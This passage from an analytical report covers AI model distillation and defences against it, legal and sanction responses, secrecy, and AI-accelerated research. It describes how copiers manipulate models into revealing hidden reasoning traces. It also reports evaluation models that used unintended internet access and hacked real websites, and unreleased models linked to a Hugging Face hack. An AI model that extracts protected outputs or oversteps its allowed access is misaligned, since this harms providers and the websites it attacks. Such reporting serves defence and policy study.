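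Refusing to answer questions on a whole subject works better, where the developer can accept the drawbacks. Claude Fable 5's safeguards stop it from answering cybersecurity questions, and Javaheri and colleagues note that the safeguards reportedly stopped a rival from using Fable to improve its own model's hacking skills. But they also block honest security staff from getting those answers, unless Anthropic approves them to use Mythos.

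### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full trace. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers also no longer reveal token probabilities, and that Anthropic, starting with Opus 4.6, no longer lets customers write the opening words of Claude's reply.

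Copiers responded by manipulating models into revealing the hidden text, as in the campaign that OpenAI linked to Moonshot. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes several layers of protection against such manipulation. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, a million attempts would yield about 2,000 traces instead of 540,000. However, OpenAI chose the attacks used in these tests, and copiers will look for new ones.

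Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence from actual use suggesting that the company's new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this refers to reasoning tokens, so the figure is a poor guide to how many ordinary answers copiers still collect.

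It is less clear how much a copier loses by having only summaries of a model's reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues had a weak model expand summaries into approximate reasoning traces, then trained a 3B Llama student on them. At first, this student did worse than one trained on the teacher's full traces. After both went through reinforcement learning, the gap essentially disappeared, and both beat a student that had received no distillation. The team got similar results with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

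This makes sense because reinforcement learning only needs a student whose attempts sometimes succeed. Training on the traces can produce such a student even if they don't accurately copy the teacher's reasoning.

OpenAI's experiment had the opposite result. According to O'Shei, students trained on exact traces outperformed those trained on summaries at coding and defensive security, even after some reinforcement learning. Both results may be correct. The Oxford team tested only mathematics and students of up to 3 billion parameters, while OpenAI used only "lightweight" reinforcement learning, and more of it might have closed the gap. OpenAI's tasks are closer to the ones where leaders now have the biggest advantage, so hiding exact traces probably does slow copiers on those tasks.

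This protection also has drawbacks for honest users. O'Shei objects that they are charged for reasoning they can't read, and that the trace often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% for blocking suspicious requests, but adds that Anthropic can still charge for a legitimate request it blocks.

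Even a low false positive rate can affect many people. Suppose 10,000 of 10 million requests come from copiers, and a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would block 9,000 requests from copiers and 9,990 from honest customers.

### Making the text a poor teacher

Another approach is to show the reasoning but make it bad for training. The best-known method comes from *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). Before the teacher writes each token, the provider uses a small stand-in for the rival's student to estimate how much training on each possible token would harm it. The provider then adjusts the teacher's raw scores:

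adjusted score = teacher's score + λ × estimated harm to the student

The number λ (lambda) sets the strength of the defence, and at zero the teacher writes normally. In the earlier example, the teacher gave "coffee" a score of 6 and "tea" a score of 4. If λ is 1 and "tea" has an estimated harm of 2, the two words tie, and the teacher writes "tea" about half the time instead of 12%. Over a long chain of reasoning, such substitutions can mislead a student, but they can also lead the teacher to a wrong answer.

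Libon and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, tested the method on 5,231 school mathematics problems. In the original evaluation, the student lost about 40% of its accuracy when the teacher lost 20%. But the copier in that evaluation asked each question only once and trained on whatever came back. Basic cleaning of the text recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. When the copier could also make twice as many requests, the student almost fully recovered at the three mildest of the five settings.

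The stronger settings make the model less reliable, which gives everyone a reason to send more requests and makes a copier's extra requests harder to spot. If a defended model gets 70% of attempts right, an honest customer needs 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.4 attempts on average to get a correct answer. Libon and colleagues calculated a similar allowance for the copier, based on how often honest customers would have to retry, and the student again recovered nearly all its accuracy.

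Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also undoes the damage. They set the defence to cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% or 86%. After reinforcement learning, the students trained on answers from the 10% and 30% settings performed almost as well as one trained on normal answers. The student from the 86% setting still did worse, but its teacher was too inaccurate for anyone to want to buy. Even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial product.

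Several newer methods try to keep the text readable. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites a finished trace so that it keeps the information people need but student models learn less from it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) takes account of which sentences matter most to the reasoning, and reports that it weakens students while keeping the text coherent. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) found that stronger protection in earlier methods often meant less accurate answers and less natural language. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes a model that answered an English question correctly but switched to another language while reasoning, which a benchmark that checks only final answers would miss.

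These methods may improve, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine configurations of output-level defences on three benchmarks and found that most gave limited protection against even the simplest copier. Every earlier study that Javaheri and colleagues knew of had also tested only immediately after distillation, before any reinforcement learning.

A provider can limit the harm to honest users by altering answers only for accounts it suspects, as the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend in their September advisory. According to SecureWorld, the suggested changes are shallower reasoning, a different but correct route to the answer, and variations in style. The provider would disclose any changes to safety researchers but not to the suspected users. A business wrongly identified as a copier would therefore pay full price for worse answers without knowing it. The tactic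 may not work for long, since the agencies say Chinese developers check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures.

### Watermarks

A watermark helps a developer prove that copying happened. In one common design, a secret key divides the model's vocabulary into two halves before each token, and the model slightly favours one half. Ordinary text uses the favoured half about 50% of the time, and the chance of 1,000 ordinary tokens reaching 55% is below 1 in 1,000. A student model trained on enough watermarked text may pick up the same bias, which the developer could look for in a rival's released model.

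Watermarking affects users very little, because it changes each word choice only slightly. But *Answer-then-Edit* points out that such methods verify copying afterwards and don't prevent it. Javaheri and colleagues add that rephrasing the text often destroys subtle patterns like these. A positive result could also be ambiguous, because a rival may have picked up watermarked answers from the public web. Even so, a watermark that survived training would be better evidence than the public now has about what went into Chinese models.

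### Finding the copier's accounts

Resellers get around Anthropic's regional limits with networks of fraudulent accounts, and the American agencies say that developers also share premium subscriptions between teams. Anthropic has tightened identity checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. The checks also make access harder for honest students and small companies. Bans have only a brief effect. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, published in Just Security, says that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

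A single account may not look suspicious. Anthropic's February figures average roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Copying is easier to recognise across a group of accounts. Anthropic looked for repetitive prompts, and also found that the accounts allegedly linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and timing. The agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance.

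Javaheri and colleagues consider this kind of detection more promising than altering answers, but think existing systems mostly find campaigns after the fact. MiniMax's alleged campaign was an exception, because Anthropic caught it while it was still running. Toner (2026) warned in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that many countermeasures would also flag legitimate activity.

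A copier can stay below each company's detection threshold by spreading its requests across Claude, GPT and Gemini. Anthropic therefore shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and the agencies want this sharing to become systematic. SecureWorld notes that competing labs have no established way to do this, and that the agencies didn't specify who would organize it or what legal protection companies would need.

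The three companies at the frontier might want protection partly because of antitrust law. Sharing the details of a fraudulent account is unlikely to cause antitrust problems. The risk is greater if the companies agree on which customers to refuse or how much of their models' reasoning to show, because such agreements can restrict competition. But an agreement would also mean that no company loses business by being the first to make its product less convenient.

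### What existing law covers

Breach of contract is the clearest claim, but a contract binds only the parties that accept it. A rival that buys conversations from a reseller may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms, and an American judgment is hard to enforce in China.

Copyright is poorly suited to stopping rivals from training on a model's output. American copyright protects the expression of human authors, so it probably doesn't cover text that a model wrote on its own, and it never covers a skill such as debugging. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026) calls the question of who ultimately owns the data in AI systems "fraught".

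A trade-secret claim is possible but untested. Toner suggests that a rival could be acquiring a secret by improper means if it uses distillation to recreate a company's training data. However, the company sells its model's answers to the public, which makes the claim harder to sustain. The claim looks stronger for hidden reasoning traces, which the company takes active steps to protect.

According to Just Security, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against unauthorised access to computers, may apply more directly when copiers use fraudulent credentials. But prosecutors would struggle to bring defendants from China to court under any of these laws.

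### NSTM-4, H.R. 8283 and sanctions

The Kratsios memorandum of 23 April (NSTM-4) made adversarial distillation a matter of national policy. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the White House plans to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate, and is exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The reported measures don't include an immediate penalty, and Lawfare doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese laboratories.

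The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, would go further. The Next Web dates its introduction to 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would require the government to assess extraction attacks, publish a list of the organisations responsible and authorise sanctions against them. The bill had apparently not become law by 15 November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged the government to pass it, arguing that it would give the United States more time to develop models safely. In October, members of both parties proposed a milder bill that would have NIST, the federal standards institute, write guidance on distillation attacks, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

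Critics of H.R. 8283 object mainly to its definition of the offence. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports concern that the definition relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. Critics would instead require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence against each organisation on the list, and explicit protection for open-source development and safety research. These changes are sensible, especially because most of the public evidence comes from the accusers.

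The executive branch could act without the bill. An article in Just Security proposes starting with the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, then cutting off their access to American cloud computing, and finally freezing their assets and barring business with them. The case of Zhipu, now usually called Z.ai, gives some reason to doubt that the first step would work. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for other reasons, yet the American agencies say it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Stronger sanctions would do more damage, but Beijing could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

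### Who else would the measures hurt?

Lambert objects that restrictions could harm ordinary research and American companies that build on Chinese open models. OpenThoughts and Thinking Machines' Inkling, for example, drew on Chinese models. Those models were open-weight, so a carefully written law against account fraud would not affect this work. Full sanctions on Alibaba or Moonshot could, because American companies might become wary of using anything those developers publish.

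Focusing too narrowly on distillation could also leave other leaks unaddressed. Toner points out that an intruder who copies the weights gets the whole model, which distillation can't achieve. Toner's preferred measures, such as sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse, would help against several kinds of attack.

### Would slower copying add weeks or months?

The formula for the lag gives a rough answer. If distillation multiplies the value of a follower's compute by d, a defence that reduces d adds:

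extra lag = ln(d before ÷ d after) ÷ ln G

Here G is the yearly growth in the leader's effective compute. If distillation now triples the value of a follower's compute, ending it completely would add about five months to the follower's lag at G = 13.5 and a little over three at G = 50. Reducing the benefit from threefold to twofold would add only one or two months. The lag would increase only once, even if the defence kept working.

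A developer is more likely to reduce rivals' training on its model than to stop it completely. If Anthropic's cut of 90 to 99% applied to the 28.8 million exchanges it attributes to Alibaba's alleged campaign, between 288,000 and 2.9 million would remain. DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 samples to distil R1 into its small models. A copier that chose its questions well could therefore keep much of the benefit after a 90% cut, though probably less after a 99% cut.

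Followers can also replace a leading model as a teacher with other sources, from paid experts to another follower's open weights. A small laboratory that loses access to Claude can use Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro instead, so how far American models stay ahead of Chinese ones depends mostly on how much the defences slow Moonshot and a few others. These companies probably need a teacher least, because they have large base models. Toner also thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up.

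The effect could be larger just after a leader's model gains a new skill, when no open-weight model can yet provide good examples of it. Followers who went without such examples for a few months would have to run more of their own experiments. The defences announced in October and November came too late to affect most of the training of the models now on sale, so the first useful evidence will come from Chinese models released in 2027.

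## Could secrecy make a lead last?

Secrecy could probably stretch a lead of a few months to about a year, but only if the leader also stopped selling access to its best model. Ordinary commercial secrecy hasn't been enough, since followers are still only months behind even though the leading developers have published less and less about their models. The best evidence that secrecy can make a lead last is recent, and it is hard to check because it concerns models that Anthropic and OpenAI have not released.

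### What a leader can hide

A leader can try to hide its model's weights, the methods that produced them, the model's outputs, or the fact that a new capability exists.

Stolen weights would end a lead overnight, because the thief gets the finished model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* and defined five security levels:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
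|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights stored only on servers, monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees | Restricted software for using the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
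| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight layers |

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a major state's top-priority operation.

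Large model weights are harder to steal because they take longer to copy. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, takes up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. If hardware limited the data leaving the server to one megabyte a second, copying the weights would take 32 days. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits work and whether legitimate users could still do their work under them.

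Methods have no such protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), notes that an idea as important as the Transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call. The report lists 44 ways attackers could obtain methods. The 20 experts consulted for it thought that even the least capable attackers could easily exploit people. Employees also often give information away by accident, in casual conversation or a conference talk.

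Outsiders can also work out some methods from a model's behaviour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as an idea that is easy to notice and reverse-engineer, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign. A stolen method is of little use to a company that lacks chips or engineers, but a company with both can apply it to every model it builds afterwards.

Outputs leak whenever a customer uses the model. The defences for models on sale slow copying down, but only withholding the model stops it.

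A lab will find it hard to hide that a capability exists, even if it restricts access to the model. In April 2026 Anthropic called Mythos too powerful for public release and shared a version with selected companies to strengthen their defences, according to Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Anthropic had already announced the model, but even without the announcement, rivals would probably have guessed from such a surge that some lab had a model this capable.

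### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for secrecy in *Lock down the labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). It rests on five premises:

1. Better methods contribute about as much to AI progress as more compute does, improving efficiency roughly threefold a year.
2. Nearly all the important new methods come from the leading AI companies, which have stopped publishing them.
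3. Rivals could not soon find these methods for themselves. Without leaks, American companies would be years ahead, and their secrets would be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute.
4. The secrets can be kept, because perhaps only dozens of people at a company need the key details of any one breakthrough.
5. Keeping them is worth the cost, even if security slows research by 10%.

Aschenbrenner concluded that failing to protect these secrets was probably the likeliest way for China to stay competitive.

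The premise about methods and compute has held up well, since most later estimates of progress in methods are at least as high as his. He was also right that the leaders would be secretive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their largest systems. But followers also invent methods, as DeepSeek did with GRPO.

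The clearest evidence that rivals can find secret methods for themselves comes from OpenAI's o1. OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and training method secret, but DeepSeek had an early version of R1 about two months after o1 came out. Rivals had expected reasoning models. SemiAnalysis cites an OpenAI paper on rewarding individual steps of reasoning and the company's hiring of the researcher Noam Brown as early clues. By mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models reason for longer before answering.

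Aschenbrenner's estimate that secret methods are worth 10 to 100 times as much compute also looks too high for the models on sale. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a tenfold advantage means that followers' methods are about two years out of date, and a hundredfold advantage means about four. Under the earlier formula, a follower should be about 16 months behind if it has a tenth of the leader's compute, its methods are ten times less efficient, and distillation triples the value of its compute. Most measured lags in 2026 are no more than half that. Either the leaders' secret methods are worth much less than a factor of ten, or followers have more compute than the formula assumes, or the leaders are keeping their best work out of the models they sell.

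The longest leads aren't clear evidence that secrecy makes a lead last either. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year, longer than any model since, and o1 had the second-longest lead. OpenAI kept the design of both secret, but it has done the same with its later models, which had shorter leads.

Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that nobody has tried what he proposed. He thought the laboratories' security was no better than a typical start-up's, and wrote that people discussed secrets at San Francisco parties and that passers-by could read them through office windows. He expected a lag of months if the companies carried on like that. The record since 2024 is therefore evidence that keeping quiet is not enough to make a lead last, but it provides little evidence about military-style security.

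### Can the secrets be kept, and at what cost to research?

Aschenbrenner's best example of successful secrecy is quantitative trading firms. People in the industry told him that an hour's conversation could give away a firm's entire advantage, yet the firms stay ahead. The comparison is weaker for AI companies that make money by letting strangers use their models, since a trading firm can profit from its methods while keeping them private. It would fit an AI company that kept its best model for itself.

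He also uses the history of the atomic bomb. Physicists everywhere knew about nuclear fission by 1939, and Leo Szilard spent the next year urging colleagues to stop publishing on it. In the autumn of 1940 Enrico Fermi's measurements suggested that graphite would work in a reactor, and this time the result stayed secret. German physicists relied on their own misleading measurement of graphite and turned to heavy water. So secrecy about one method can matter even when everybody knows the goal is possible. But a rival AI company can run thousands of experiments and check each on a benchmark, so one wrong result is less likely to mislead it for long.

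How much secrecy slows the leader's own research depends on how strict it is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the lower levels of protection for methods need little more than good practice, while the upper levels could require shielded rooms, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Their main recommendation is compartmentalisation, where each person sees only what their own work requires. This reduces the number of people who could leak everything, but it also leaves fewer people able to see how one team's result might help with another's problem. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a forum post, argues that security good enough to stop a state would greatly slow both safety and capabilities research.

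To see how much slowdown a leader could accept, suppose secrecy makes rivals learn each new method six months later. If it also slows the leader's progress in methods by 10%, the leader loses a tenth of a year's progress every year, so the benefit lasts five years. If it slows that progress by half, the benefit is gone after one year. This assumes that rivals don't slow down too, which they might if they mostly copy the leader. Aschenbrenner's premise is therefore reasonable if the slowdown is 10%, but nobody has shown that the security he wants would slow progress by only about 10%.

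### The models that stay inside

Leaders have always had their models for some time before customers did. SemiAnalysis puts the delay at 218 days for GPT-4 and, if Mythos finished training in mid-February, about 114 days for Fable 5. Other evidence gives a similar range. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen notes that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before launch, but that outside testing of GPT-4o began only about two and a half months before launch. A commenter on the forum post *If the trend toward long periods of internal-only deployment continues* infers a delay of two to nine months for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

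These delays affect the measured lag as follows:

internal lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5's score on the Progress Index 148 days after Fable 5's release. Adding Anthropic's 114 days and subtracting the 12 days between Moonshot's announcement and the publication of the weights gives a lead of 250 days, a little over eight months instead of five. That is probably too high, because Moonshot must have had the finished model for some time before announcing it, and Anthropic's model improved while it was private. Epoch AI found that an early internal version of Mythos Preview was much weaker at hacking than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April.

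In 2026 the leaders also began to hold back models or parts of them. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI said it would soon release the model broadly but limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

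Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no plans to release an internal model it calls Model 2, though it uses the model heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to sell.

Model 2 was modestly ahead of Anthropic's other models on general tests. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz calculates that it led by 1.5 points on Anthropic's version of the ECI, or about a month of progress. Its lead was larger on a test of whether a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, where it scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have specialised Model 2 for internal work, or may have worried that releasing it would be dangerous or speed up rivals.

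By November the internal lead was apparently much bigger. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The companies had struggled to make these models safe enough to release, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some insiders wanted to stop training them.

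The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" can't be converted into months. But the claim has some public support. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputed the gap. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

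Public lag figures leave out models that never go on sale, so Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro could be accurate even if the real gap is much larger. Followers may have private models too. Epoch AI noted in April that Alibaba seemed to be moving towards closed releases. But followers probably have less to hide, because they have fewer chips to train models they won't sell and they need impressive releases to attract customers and investors.

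### Would withholding the best model stop the followers?

Interconnected, a newsletter whose author visited most of China's leading laboratories in 2026, argues that restricting models such as Mythos and Fable would be only a temporary setback for Chinese developers. It says independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot distil because China has no good equivalent of the American firms that pay experts to write training data. Like Beren Millidge, the author thinks Chinese companies could buy such data at home if they had to. Interconnected expected the laboratories inside large technology companies to suffer least, because they have their own data. That expectation is less convincing if Anthropic is right that operators linked to Alibaba ran the largest distillation campaign.

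The formula gives a rough idea of the size of the setback. Suppose that withholding the model ends distillation completely, which previously tripled the value of a follower's compute, and that strict secrecy delays each new method by six months:

| | Methods improve 2.7-fold a year | Methods improve tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lag with distillation and no delay in methods | 6 months | 4 months |
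| Added by ending distillation | 5 months | 3 months |
| Added by delaying methods | 2 months | 4 months |
| New lag | 13 months | 11 months |

Near-complete secrecy would therefore lengthen the lag to about a year. This would be a large one-time gain, but the lag would not grow further unless the leader also began to improve faster than its rivals. The calculation also favors secrecy because it assumes that no other company sells a model worth learning from. For that to be true, the leader's American rivals would have to withhold their models too. GPT-5.5, for example, trailed Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber index but was still two to three months ahead of the trend.

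### What the leader and everyone else would lose

The most obvious cost of secrecy is lost revenue. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annual revenue after releasing its coding agent, Claude Code, in May 2025. That is about $5.4 billion a month, and two months of it would cover the company's computing bill for a recent quarter. A leader that withheld its best model could keep selling older ones, but followers can nearly match those and charge less. It would have to fund its next model from sales in the most competitive part of the market.

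Outsiders would also find fewer mistakes. Mowshowitz describes an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three in which they hacked real websites. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. If OpenAI had not disclosed its problems, Anthropic might have taken longer to find these. With a purely internal model, the public depends on what the company chooses to disclose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew its main finding from Anthropic's own report, which is also where most people learned that Model 2 existed.

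Withholding a model does not remove its risks, either. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face.

Finally, secrecy would give a few people a great deal of power. If the strongest models stayed inside two or three companies, their executives would decide who benefited first, and could use the models in business or research before anyone else had anything comparable. Some employees told Mills they already fear that executives will put profit before safety. One proposal is for companies to keep the models private but sell products built with them in fields such as science and mathematics. A finished proof gives a copier much less to train on than a chat service does, so this would protect the lead and recover some of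 the lost revenue, but the companies would still control access. Aschenbrenner argues for government involvement because he thinks only a state can protect the weights from another state. That would move much of the control to officials without spreading it more widely.

### Does openness keep a leader ahead?

Some people think a leader gains more from openness than it loses. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in July 2024 that publishing weights would let many developers improve Meta's models and that outside scrutiny would make the models safer. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing the Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

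Meta published its models' weights but did not stay at the frontier. Llama 3.1 405B was briefly level with the best closed model in 2024, but its successor, Llama 4, disappointed. Meta reportedly began planning closed models, though it later said that it would eventually offer open versions. Openness has worked better for followers. DeepSeek's success with R1 persuaded Baidu, a Chinese search company that had favoured closed models, to publish its models' weights too, and Chinese models now have a large share of downloads. But no open-weight developer has turned that popularity into a lasting lead, probably because closed companies can read its papers and study its models while keeping their own work private.

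The argument supports selling a model more strongly than publishing its weights. Customers fund the next model and show the developer where the current one fails, and a famous product helps recruit researchers. Anthropic got all of this from Claude Code without publishing Claude's weights. It would have got much less from a model that only its own staff could use.

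## Could AI that does AI research make leads grow?

Secrecy would lengthen a lead once, but a lead keeps growing only if the leader improves faster than its rivals. That could happen now that AI does part of AI research. Anthropic seems to have improved its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before, and AI probably accounts for most of its current speed-up. Whether the gap widens depends on how much AI also speeds up the followers, and nobody has published a comparable measurement for any of them.

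### Why past leads may be a poor guide

Some people argue that leads will grow because the best models now speed up the research behind the next ones. The leader has better models than its followers, including some it hasn't released, and more chips to run them on, so its research should speed up more than theirs. The gap should then widen even if followers remain as good at copying as ever. People who expect leads to keep vanishing rely on the record since 2023, but human researchers did most of the work in that period.

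Epoch AI called AI assistance with AI research a "wildcard" in April 2026. It thought the gains were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" at the time, but could eventually widen the gap even if the difference in computing power stayed the same.

### A constant lag and a growing one

The argument covers two effects. We can compare them in "old months", where one old month is the progress a developer made in a month before AI helped.

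Suppose a leader is four months ahead when its AI triples its research speed. Four months later, the follower has equally good models, and its speed triples too. During those four months, the leader makes 12 months of progress at the old speed and the follower makes four, so the gap grows from four months of old-speed progress to 12. The gap then stays the same size because both are moving at the same speed, and the follower is still four months behind.

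Now suppose the follower gets less help because it has weaker models and fewer chips. The leader works at 3 times the old speed and the follower at 1.5 times, both starting on the same day. In six months the leader makes 18 old months of progress and the follower 9, which adds 9 to the gap. The gap keeps growing for as long as the speeds differ:

| Months since the speed-up | Gap in old months | Backward-looking lag (months) | Forward-looking lag (months) |
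|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 13 | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| 12 | 22 | 7.3 | 14.7 |

The backward-looking lag, the measure analysts usually publish, falls at first. The follower is now making the same progress the leader made earlier, but 1.5 times as fast, so it seems to be catching up. The lag takes more than five months to return to its starting value, and by then the gap has tripled.

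### How much faster is Anthropic moving?

The best evidence that AI speeds up a leader comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal data and about 15 interviews. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, according to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

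METR's main estimate is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR offers two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

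Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80% figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions covered "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". So Anthropic, at least, believes its recent methods would help its rivals.

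The speed-up is also hard to see from outside the labs. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the scores of released models alone could be explained by a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace of progress. That explanation fails once unreleased models are included.

A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in three steps:

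1. Capability depends on training compute as well as methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers have to work about 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Each new method is harder to find than the last. After several months of faster progress, the necessary speed-up is perhaps tenfold.

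Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold from internal models. This matches Cotra's estimate but supports it only weakly, because people often misjudge how much a tool helps them and Cotra's figure is very uncertain.

### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests a narrower skill, choosing good experiments, which matters a great deal when chips are scarce. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks include selecting training data and fine-tuning models, and each attempt gets 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

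A model's efficiency is the compute the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needed. A model that takes 20 hours to match an expert's 40-hour result has an efficiency of 2. A separate measure compares final results, regardless of how quickly the model reached them.

| Model | Efficiency (best expert = 1) | Final result (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
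| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 0.09 | 0.23 |

The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final results have kept doubling every 14.6 months. Models have become much quicker at reaching an expert's result but only slightly better at going beyond it.

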